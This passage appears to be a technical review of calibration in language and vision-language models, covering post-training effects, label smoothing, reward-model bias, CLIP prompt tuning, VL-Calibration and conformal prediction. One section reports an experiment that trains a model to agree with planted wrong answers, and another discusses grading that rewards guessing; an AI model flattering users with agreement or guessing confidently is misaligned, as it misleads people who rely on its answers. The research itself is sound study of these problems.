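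Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of why base models are calibrated helps to sort these proposals. They measure confidence by how many sampled answers share a meaning, and their theory depends on what a model can predict about its own answers. If a model is overconfident in "Paris" on some questions, training has to lower the probability of every answer that means Paris, starting with the first token, before the model has produced the answer. That adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can already estimate from the question how likely it is to answer Paris, though it doesn't need to know whether Paris is right.

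The theory leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained to maximize a reward need not be, because the proof relies on training that minimizes prediction error. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break calibration, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning.

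More than 650 evaluations tested these predictions on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, difficult facts and two levels of mathematics, and each model answered every question 50 times. Base models that replied with a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, and small ones were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

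Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of attempts produced it. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer that is almost certain to be right, the confidence is 0.6 and the accuracy is close to 1. Chain-of-thought reasoning can therefore break calibration even without post-training. A model such as GPT-6 Astra, which has been post-trained and always reasons, meets neither of the theory's conditions.

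Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. They added a small trainable component to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. The original model tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were accurate and to have higher calibration error where they were poor. This is a correlation across models and response styles, but it supports the theory's specific condition.

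The most useful comparison is between three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised tuning on example conversations, and that version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to raise the probability of responses that people preferred relative to those they rejected, without a separate reward model. The base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised tuning minimizes the same kind of prediction error as pretraining and DPO does not. But this is a single lineage, and the DPO stage used different data as well as a different objective. The theory also gives no reason to expect calibration to survive preference training, but it doesn't imply that such training must damage calibration.

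### Supervised tuning and softer targets

Supervised tuning can worsen calibration. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models on two public instruction datasets, without reinforcement learning. They tested the models on two benchmarks of translated MMLU-style questions, one covering 29 languages and the other 42. ECE rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Both exceptions were Mistral-7B on the 29-language benchmark, where ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13.

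These results can be reconciled with the theory. Minimizing prediction error encourages calibration on data that resemble the training data, and exam questions in dozens of languages do not much resemble the instructions and responses used for tuning. For example, tuning raised confidence in Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, but left accuracy unchanged.

Huang and colleagues tried label smoothing as a remedy. Ordinary supervised training sets a target of 1 for the token that appears in the example and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing moves a share β of the target to a uniform distribution over all K possible tokens:

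new target = (1 − β) × old target + β ÷ K

With β = 0.1 and only four possible tokens, the targets would be 0.925 for the observed token and 0.025 for each of the others. Complete certainty then no longer minimizes the training loss. The table shows ECE on the 42-language benchmark for OpenHermes, one of the tuning datasets.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned with label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
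| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Smoothing the training targets lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons between tuned models, with almost no loss of accuracy. Since each pair differs only in those targets, this is good evidence that all-or-nothing targets contribute to overconfidence.

Huang and colleagues speculate that supervised tuning harms calibration by making a model's internal features less diverse. A language model represents each prompt as a vector of features, which are more diverse when they vary more independently of one another. Earlier theoretical work gives a bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data that is tighter when the features are more diverse, and other studies found that fine-tuning reduces this diversity. Huang and colleagues did not measure feature diversity in their own models.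 Label smoothing counteracts overconfidence whatever its source, so its success doesn't show that lost diversity was the cause.

### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, which a standard result makes clear. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is now the weight of that penalty, the best solution is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

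Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first receives one more unit of reward than the second, and the penalty weight β is 0.5. The first answer's probability rises to 0.945, and a smaller β would raise it further. If the original 0.7 matched how often such answers were right, the new value is badly overconfident. The formula does not tie the final probability to how often the answer is correct.

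In *preference collapse*, a model strongly favours certain responses over others that people also like. If 60 percent of people prefer one response and 40 percent another, a collapsed model gives the first almost every time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where a model puts too much probability on one option. Across several models and alignment methods, further training to restore calibration lowered ECE from 14.2–20.1 percent to 2.4–6.5 percent.

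That large repair doesn't establish that preference collapse caused the overconfidence, because further training could undo the overconfidence even if something else had caused it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports that most preference-tuned models can regain calibration without losing performance, but that heavy fine-tuning for better performance can make this impossible.

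The evidence is stronger that reward models, the networks that score responses during RLHF, are themselves biased, at least when a model states its confidence in words or numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a standard test set, then compared copies of the same response with high (7 to 10) and low (0 to 3) scores. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response.

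To test whether this bias affects the trained model, they fine-tuned the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The corrected reward model still ranked responses that had no confidence scores about as well as before. They then trained language models with either the original or the corrected reward model, using the same algorithm and the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score.

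Training with the corrected reward model lowered ECE on all six question sets for both Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, by about 0.08 on average, when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. For example, Llama 3 8B's ECE on a set of science questions fell from 0.096 to 0.027. Only the reward model changed, so the comparison identifies its bias as a cause of the models' stated overconfidence.

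Ranking ability did not improve in the same way. After training with the corrected reward model, Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.011 on the science questions, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely above chance. It answered 89 percent of the questions correctly, so it could have achieved much the same result by stating 89 percent confidence in every answer. Lowering ECE in this way would be little use to a system that has to decide which answers to withhold.

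In the same table, reinforcement learning did not always worsen the calibration of stated confidence. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, harmed calibration. For direct answers, ECE rose for Mistral-7B on five of the six question sets, by less than 2 points each time, but fell for Llama 3 8B on four of the six.

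One possible reason is that the prompts in ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias had little effect. With such prompts added and the same biased reward model, ECE was higher than before reinforcement learning in 10 of 12 cases. On questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 0.461 to 0.548 for Llama 3 8B. The bias appears to matter most when the training prompts ask the model to state its confidence.

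A second method from the same team leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

A response that scores 1 point above average gains 1 point for a stated confidence of 1.0 and loses 0.6 for a confidence of 0.2. For a response below average, the signs reverse. This method also lowered ECE relative to the biased reward model in all 12 direct-answer comparisons. Both methods use the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness, so they can still reward high confidence in a wrong answer that people find appealing.

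### Rewards for agreeing with the user

People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewards based on their preferences may teach a model to agree. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such training damages calibration. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers.

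On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained to agree. The increase of 0.006 from before training to the model trained to agree could easily be chance (p = 0.38), so the calibration collapse in the paper's title did not occur. A test of this size can't reliably detect such a small change, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. In an informal check before training, the model resisted the pressure to agree and corrected the planted answer in two of three cases.

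Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because the reward combined agreement with up to 0.5 points for language that sounded certain, the same kind of bias that Leng and colleagues studied separately. It is also unclear whether the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. Sahoo calls it a pretrained model in one place and refers to its instruction tuning in another, so some of the damage from post-training may have occurred before the experiment began.

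After recalibration with matrix scaling, ECE was 0.042 for the model trained to agree, 0.037 for the control and 0.060 for the starting model. Sahoo attributes the difference between the first two to lasting damage from the reward. However, the model trained to agree was better calibrated than the starting model, and all three figures come from only 800 questions.

### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

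A short calculation makes Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing precise. Under the usual scoring, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which beats the 0 for "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A different rule removes this incentive by subtracting t ÷ (1 − t) points for an error. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of −0.6. A model that maximizes its score should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions.

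The arithmetic is correct, but it explains guessing better than it explains miscalibration. A model could guess every time and still accurately state 20 percent confidence in its guesses. Right-or-wrong grading ignores the stated confidence, so it doesn't reward the model for reporting it accurately or for exaggerating it. The argument applies to calibration mainly when readers take an unhedged answer as a sign of high confidence, or when training for the test score also sharpens the token probabilities.

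In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning degrade calibration. They cite earlier work for this and present no experiment of their own. They also warn that the obvious remedy, teaching a model to say "I don't know", may make it withhold answers it would have got right. Rewards built on scoring rules, which a later section covers, are meant to avoid this problem by grading the confidence itself.

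The explanation from Kalai and colleagues remains an argument from incentives, because they did not train the same model under two grading rules and compare the results. Experiments with TruthRL, the training method described earlier, offer some support for the link between scoring and guessing. In those experiments, models abstained far more often and gave fewer wrong answers when the reward ranked an abstention above an error than when it treated the two alike. But that result concerns how often a model guesses and provides little evidence about calibration.

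### Stated confidence in tuned models

A well-known result from Tian and colleagues qualifies the finding that post-training damages calibration. Tuned models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, as in the gpt-3.5-turbo results given earlier. If that held in general, users would still have a well-calibrated signal after post-training had distorted the token probabilities.

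In all six chat models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated percentages were worse calibrated than the token probabilities of the answer letters. ECE averaged 0.608 for the percentages and 0.220 for the token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps largely because they asked a model about its own best guesses, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about options the model would have rejected.

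The same model can look moderately overconfident or severely miscalibrated depending on which answers the test covers. Suppose a model answers 73 percent of four-option questions correctly and states 90 percent confidence in any answer it is asked about. If the test covers only the answers the model chose, its ECE is 0.17. If the test covers all four options, the ECE is 0.65, because only a quarter of the answers are correct.

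The prompts may matter too. Listing several guesses, as gpt-3.5-turbo did, makes a model produce alternatives before it assigns a probability, whereas judging one option at a time does not. The models also differ in size and training. Tian and colleagues' result still holds for the prompts and models they tested, but it compares two signals within a tuned model, so it doesn't show that post-training improves stated confidence. In the comparison that includes base models, average ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.393 before tuning to 0.549 after it, with the same plain prompt.

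## Calibration experiments on vision-language models

Fine-tuning also changes calibration in vision-language models, but less uniformly than in text models. In CLIP-type models, the effect depends on whether a class appeared in the fine-tuning data. In generative models, training on questions about images usually raises confidence, which can raise or lower ECE depending on the model's initial calibration.

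### How CLIP turns similarity into confidence

A CLIP-type model scores each label by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the image's vector and the label's vector point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It multiplies the similarities by a constant, usually 100, before applying softmax, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If there are two labels, with similarities of 0.25 and 0.23, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Doubling the gap to 0.04 raises that probability to 0.98.

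Zero-shot CLIP uses a hand-written phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", with no further training. Prompt tuning keeps both of CLIP's networks fixed and replaces the words before the class name with a few trainable vectors. CoOp, a widely used method, trains these vectors to predict the labels of a small training set, often with 16 images per class. KgCoOp adds a penalty for the distance between each label's text embedding and the one produced by the hand-written phrase.

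The usual test divides a dataset's classes into base classes, which appear in training, and new classes, which do not. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025) reports results of this test on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs sorted by car model. Zero-shot CLIP was almost perfectly calibrated on both groups. CoOp became overconfident on the new classes and KgCoOp became underconfident on the base classes, but each stayed calibrated on the other group.

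An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a slightly different pattern. It tested seven prompt-tuning methods on 11 datasets, and the tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. In one exception, tuning on ImageNet with a method called ProDA raised ECE from 0.036 to 0.048 on base classes but lowered it from 0.021 to 0.016 on new ones.

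Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem. In the 2024 study, fitting it to ProDA's base classes lowered ECE on those classes to 0.019 but raised it to 0.039 on new classes. The model had been underconfident on the base classes, so scaling raised its confidence on all classes, including new classes where its accuracy didn't justify the increase.

### Why new classes suffer

CoOp's training raises the score of the right label and lowers the scores of all the others. Since the image vectors can't change, it does this by spreading the label vectors apart. The same learned vectors precede every class name, so the label vectors of new classes spread out as well.

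The 2025 study measured this spread as the average distance from each label vector to its nearest neighbours. On a dataset of human actions, CoOp increased the spread considerably for both base and new classes. On a dataset of textures, the gap between the top score and the other scores widened for both groups. Accuracy rose to match the higher confidence on the base classes but hardly changed on the new ones.

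KgCoOp's penalty limits the spread, so confidence stays near its zero-shot level while accuracy on the base classes rises. This leaves the model underconfident on those classes. A stronger penalty brought the spread closer to that of zero-shot CLIP. The researchers varied the penalty directly, so this is better evidence than a correlation between methods, although the penalty may also affect confidence in other ways.

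The 2024 team looked at individual classes instead. On Stanford Cars, the further a new class's label vector lay from those of the base classes, the higher the model's confidence and calibration error tended to be. They built a repair on this, called Distance-Aware Calibration (DAC), which multiplies all the scores for an image by

exp(−distance after tuning) ÷ exp(−distance before tuning)

where the distance is the average from the predicted label's vector to its nearest base-class vectors. If tuning moves a label from a distance of 0.6 to 0.8, the factor is 0.82. A score gap of 4 then shrinks to about 3.3, and with two labels the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.96. For base classes the factor is fixed at 1.

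DAC lowered CoOp's ECE by an average of 6.84 percentage points over the 11 datasets, and by as much as 16 points. DAC needs only the names of the new classes, not images of them. It can't correct underconfidence on base classes.

The fix from the 2025 study, Dynamic Outlier Regularization, uses nouns from a large dictionary that are related to the base classes but not among them. During training, it penalizes changes in the vectors of these nouns, while the vectors of the base labels can still change freely. Wang and colleagues report that it reduces CoOp's ECE by an average of 8.09 percentage points, again over 11 datasets.

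Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, explain both errors through decision margins. A margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any wrong label. They argue that tuning makes margins too small on base classes and too large on new ones. Their repair adds this term to the training loss:

−α × average margin + β × variance of the margins

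Minimizing it favours margins that are large on average but similar across images. The weights α and β set the balance between the two aims.

The evidence for the explanation is that more variable margins correlated with lower ECE on base classes and higher ECE on new ones. This doesn't establish that tuning shrank the base-class margins, and the 2025 study found that the gap between scores widened on base classes too. A model can also become underconfident with larger margins if its accuracy rises faster than its confidence.

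Used alone, the margin term can raise ECE on new classes, so Sharifdeen and colleagues add a second term that keeps the average and covariance of the label vectors close to those of the original CLIP. In tests with CoOp on 11 datasets, the two terms together gave lower ECE on new classes than plain CoOp or DAC, most clearly for aircraft and cars. They also reduced the error on base classes.

### Training a language model to see

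Developers usually build a generative vision-language model from an existing language model. LLaVA-1.5, for example, combines an image network with Vicuna, a chat model. The first stage of training adjusts only a small layer that connects the two. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains both that layer and the language model on questions and answers about images.

In *Unveiling Uncertainty*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 after each stage, and Qwen-VL with its chat version. They used multiple-choice questions from seven image datasets and took confidence from token probabilities. The table gives ECE before and after tuning. MMBench is a general test, and MathVerse tests mathematics with diagrams.

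| Model | MMBench | MathVerse | Average of seven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.118 → 0.075 | 0.059 → 0.202 | 0.100 → 0.096 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.235 → 0.101 | 0.106 → 0.197 | 0.167 → 0.112 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.137 → 0.079 | 0.055 → 0.146 | 0.113 → 0.104 |

ECE fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine. Chen and colleagues conclude that changes in calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning, but their confidence and accuracy figures suggest a link. Average confidence was below accuracy in 19 of the 21 cases before tuning and above it in 17 afterwards. On MMBench, for instance, LLaVA-1.5 13B's accuracy rose from 64 to 74 percent, while its average confidence rose from 0.42 to 0.84.

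Tuning therefore pushed these models towards overconfidence, as it does text models. ECE still often fell, because the models had started out underconfident. On MathVerse the rise in confidence was harmful, since both LLaVA models became less accurate while confidence more than doubled in the larger model and rose by three-quarters in the smaller.

Some of the ECE figures are mostly noise. All the accuracies on the RealworldQA dataset are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 questions. On a test of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE near 0.1 with ten equally filled bins. The reported values range from 0.058 to 0.131.

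Chen and colleagues also checked whether learning to handle images harms calibration on text. They compared four vision-language models with related language models on five text-only tests. ECE fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons and rose in seven, so calibration did not generally get worse. One of the largest increases was on a set of science questions, from 0.064 for Vicuna 13B to 0.177 for the LLaVA model built on it.

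Neither experiment isolates the effect of post-training. Vicuna was already a chat model before LLaVA's first stage, and because that stage trains only a connecting layer, the resulting model has had little training in answering questions about images. The Qwen-VL comparison is closer to the base-and-chat comparisons for text, but it covers only one model. None of the generative-model studies discussed here measures a single model's calibration at each step from pretraining through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

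### When the image gets worse

A well-calibrated model should become less confident when an image no longer contains the information it needs. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that mattered for the answer. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence stayed almost the same.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make its confidence more sensitive to image degradation. The model answered each question once with the original image and once with a noisy copy, and the training reward included a bonus when its confidence was higher on the original. The table shows how confidence changed on a set of competition mathematics problems when their images were degraded in four ways.

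| Change to the image | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Part covered | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Confidence here measures how sharply the token probabilities peak, averaged over the whole response. It is not a probability, so the changes can exceed 1. Much of a response consists of connecting words that don't depend on the image, which may be one reason the measure barely changed before training.

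Greater sensitivity brought little improvement in calibration. On undamaged images, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622 and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594. The reward offers a possible explanation. Besides the bonus for sensitivity, it adds the rescaled confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected value of this part is

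(2p − 1) × confidence

If an answer has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct, the expected reward is 0.2 times the confidence, which is highest at a confidence of 1. The reward therefore pushes confidence towards 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, and towards 0 for every other answer. With a reward based on the Brier score, the expected reward would instead be highest at a confidence of 0.6.

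Image quality does sometimes affect a model's confidence. Chen and colleagues added noise to pictures of animals and other organisms and found that noisier images often lowered confidence. Adding written descriptions raised it again. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence on the answer option alone, so the noise could affect the score more directly than in Du and colleagues' average over a whole response.

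### Token and stated confidence

As in text models, token probabilities and stated confidence can disagree in vision-language models. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected both from five open models and two OpenAI models on multiple-choice questions about images. A model could state high confidence in an option it gave a low token probability, and its stated confidences for the options did not have to add up to 1.

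Dang and colleagues correct confidence with a form of logistic scaling that takes five inputs instead of one: the two signals, a measure of how well they agree, and two measures of how concentrated the token probabilities are. No input can have a negative weight, so stronger evidence never lowers the resulting confidence. A final shift makes average confidence equal to overall accuracy without changing the ranking, but errors at particular confidence levels can remain. They report lower ECE than with either signal alone.

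In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four multimodal models judged whether pieces of legal evidence were real or synthetic, and all four were less accurate when they stated higher confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65 percent of the time at a confidence of 5 and 29 percent of the time at 7, and it gave the 7 far more often. Discarding all but its most confident judgments would have left the least accurate ones. The models' average confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8, compared with 5.2 for people.

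### VL-Calibration

*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, April 2026) trains a model to state two confidence scores, to help users tell perception errors from reasoning errors. The model describes the image, reasons from the description and gives an answer. It then rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence from 0 to 10, and these ratings are converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

The harmonic mean combines the two:

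combined confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)

The combined value stays close to the lower score. If visual confidence is 0.9 and reasoning confidence is 0.3, the combined value is 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.6.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to maximize

correct − 2 × (combined − correct)² − 0.4 × (visual − visual target)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The middle part is a Brier penalty on the combined confidence. Reasoning confidence has no target of its own and learns only through this penalty.

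The visual target is harder to obtain because the training data do not indicate whether a description of the image is accurate. Xiao and colleagues estimate this target from the model's own probabilities in three steps.

1. They hide 80 percent of the image and measure how much the token probabilities of the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image.
2. They measure the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours particular words.
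3. They subtract the logarithm of the entropy from the logarithm of the change, standardize the result within each training batch and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1.

The last step makes the target relative, so a description that is average for its batch gets 0.5 whether or not most descriptions in the batch are accurate. Visual confidence is therefore trained to rank descriptions, and a value of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance of accuracy. It separated correct from incorrect descriptions moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.746 on 1,500 image descriptions that a Gemini model had graded.

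Finally, when a response does worse than the model's other attempts at the same question, training penalizes words in the description up to 10 percent more if their visual target is low and up to 10 percent less if it is high.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly mathematics and science questions with images. The table shows averages, and "best rival" is the strongest of the other methods they retrained for comparison.

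| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, untrained | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| 4B, best rival | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| 4B, VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| 8B, untrained | 0.610 | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| 8B, best rival | 0.731 | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| 8B, VL-Calibration | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.071 |

Much of the drop in ECE from the untrained models came with a large rise in accuracy, so comparing VL-Calibration with the best competing method is more informative. At 4B, that method is RLCR, which trains a single confidence score with a Brier penalty. VL-Calibration is only slightly more accurate than RLCR, but its ECE is about 40 percent lower, and it is clearly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Results vary by benchmark, and the 4B model's ECE was still 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, a hard test covering many academic subjects.

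Asking for two separate scores, with the same training as RLCR, only lowered ECE from 0.167 to 0.164. Adding the visual target lowered it to 0.121, and adjusting the penalties on individual words lowered it to 0.098. Xiao and colleagues report that the final improvement over RLCR is statistically significant over five runs, but all five used the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

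The trained model's confidence also drops sharply when the image is missing. When images were removed from a set of mathematics problems, the 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.926 to 0.698 before VL-Calibration training and from 0.834 to 0.218 after it.

### Does confidence depend on the reasoning?

In VL-Calibration, a model judges its description and its reasoning separately, which suggests that its confidence reflects what it has written. Yang, Han and colleagues tested this directly in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026). They argue that stated confidence is largely independent of the written response, and that calibration training can make it more independent.

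The first test replaced one part of a response with a different version and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence score before and after the change. Confidence counted as nearly unchanged if the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, was at most 0.1. The table gives the share of nearly unchanged cases for the 4B model on four mathematics benchmarks.

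| Part replaced | Before VL-Calibration | After VL-Calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The difference was much smaller in the 8B model, where the share for image descriptions rose from 64–73 percent to 70–79 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the original model gave one confidence score after free-form text, while the trained model gave two scores after text in a fixed format, and the researchers averaged the divergences for the two scores.

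The "nearly unchanged" category also includes cases where confidence changes noticeably. Suppose a model gives a score of 9 with probability 0.9 and a score of 5 with probability 0.1, and the replacement changes those probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Average confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.74, but the divergence is only 0.09, so the case counts as nearly unchanged.

The second test hid some or all of the model's response just before the model stated its confidence. Average confidence fell slightly as more of the response was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden. Before calibration training, showing the model its full response raised average confidence by 0.043 in the 4B model and 0.079 in the 8B model, compared with showing none of it. After training, showing the full response lowered average confidence by 0.012 and 0.018, respectively.

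Yang and colleagues compare this with VL-Calibration-8B's low ECE of 0.081, which is the average of Xiao and colleagues' published results for ten of their thirteen benchmarks rather than a new measurement.

The average difference in confidence can be near zero even when a model uses its reasoning heavily. For example, a model that is right on 70 percent of questions might state a confidence of 0.7 every time when its reasoning is hidden, but 0.95 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half when the reasoning is visible. Its average confidence is 0.7 in both cases. Any model that is calibrated with and without its reasoning must have the same average confidence both times, because both averages equal its accuracy. A better test of whether the model uses its reasoning would compare AUROC or the Brier score with the reasoning visible and hidden.

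The third test measured how confidence changed after words of hesitation, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 57 percent of the trained 4B model's responses and 22 percent of the original's. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 after 49 percent of hesitations in the trained model and 78.5 percent in the original, so the trained model's confidence changed by more than that more often. Neither model's confidence fell consistently. A fall isn't always appropriate, though, because a model that rechecks its answer may find that it is correct.

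The fourth test gives the strongest evidence. Yang and colleagues had other models write a correct response to each question and then introduced one error into the description, the reasoning or the answer. On average, confidence was only 0.053 higher for the correct version in the trained 4B model and 0.065 higher in the trained 8B model. Before calibration training, the differences were 0.059 and 0.084.

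Such small differences are a serious weakness when the error is in the answer itself, because confidence should then fall steeply. They are less clearly a weakness when the error is in the description or the reasoning. In those two cases the final answer was still correct and the model could still see the image, so a model that checked the answer for itself would have good reason to stay confident.

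### What low ECE requires

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence does not depend on its written reasoning. Calibration is defined only by the confidence and whether the answer is right, so a model could be calibrated by recognizing how hard a question is and stating how often it gets such questions right. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration in base models likewise relies on what a model can predict from the question before writing anything.

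Yang and colleagues suggest that VL-Calibration has learned its usual accuracy at each level of difficulty. It has learned more than its average accuracy on each benchmark, because VL-Calibration-8B's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.84 on the ten they used, well above chance. The steep drop in confidence without images also suggests that the confidence score uses information from the picture. That information could reach the score without passing through the written description.

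A good estimate of difficulty may be enough for deciding which questions to abstain on, but it does not help in choosing between several answers to the same question. If a model answers a question ten times and is right seven times, a confidence of 0.7 on every attempt does not show which three answers are wrong. An estimate of difficulty would also miss a careless misreading of an easy chart, and a person who reads the explanation beside the score might wrongly assume that a high score means the explanation is sound.

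Comparing a model's confidence across repeated answers to the same question would show whether that confidence reflects the particular attempt or only the question. It reflects the attempt if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and only the question if it is the same for both.

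## What a conformal guarantee says about confidence

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence without correcting it. Its prediction sets contain the right answer with a probability the user chooses, such as 80 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly overconfident. That makes the method attractive for models with unreliable confidence, but it also means the guarantee is not evidence that a model is calibrated.

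### From confidence to a set of answers

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, in four steps.

1. Choose a score that uses the model's output to measure how poorly a candidate answer fits a question. A higher score means a worse fit.
2. Take a calibration set of n questions that played no part in training, and compute the score of the correct answer to each.
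3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up, and α is the share of prediction sets that may miss the right answer.
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep those at or below the threshold.

The simplest score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the answer. The method is called LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier", when it uses this score. Suppose nine calibration questions produce scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the error target is 20 percent. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so an option enters the set if its probability is at least 0.30.

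| Probabilities of the four options | LAC prediction set |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | First option |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | First two options |
| 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | Empty |

An empty set counts as a miss, so LAC can return one and still meet its target. Stricter targets need more calibration data. With nine examples and a 5 percent target, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the method has to include every option. It needs at least 19 examples before it can exclude any option at that target.

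### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on ranks. Imagine adding the score of the new question's correct answer to the nine calibration scores and sorting all ten. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. The prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when that score is no higher than the eighth calibration score, which happens when it lands in one of the first eight places. The probability is therefore 8 in 10. In general,

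P(set contains the correct answer) = k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

If no scores are tied, conformal coverage exceeds the target by less than 1 ÷ (n + 1), because k is rounded up. Ties can raise coverage further but cannot push it below the target.

The step about equally likely places requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from one large pool satisfy this. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the questions need not be independent. Questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed list are exchangeable, even though each draw affects what remains. Exchangeability fails when the calibration questions are trivia and the new question is medical.

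The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, though the sets would then be large, arbitrary selections of answers. A better score makes the sets smaller and more informative at the same coverage.

This guarantee is called marginal because it is an average, taken partly over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across those sets. At a 20 percent error target, its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration examples and about 2 points with 500.

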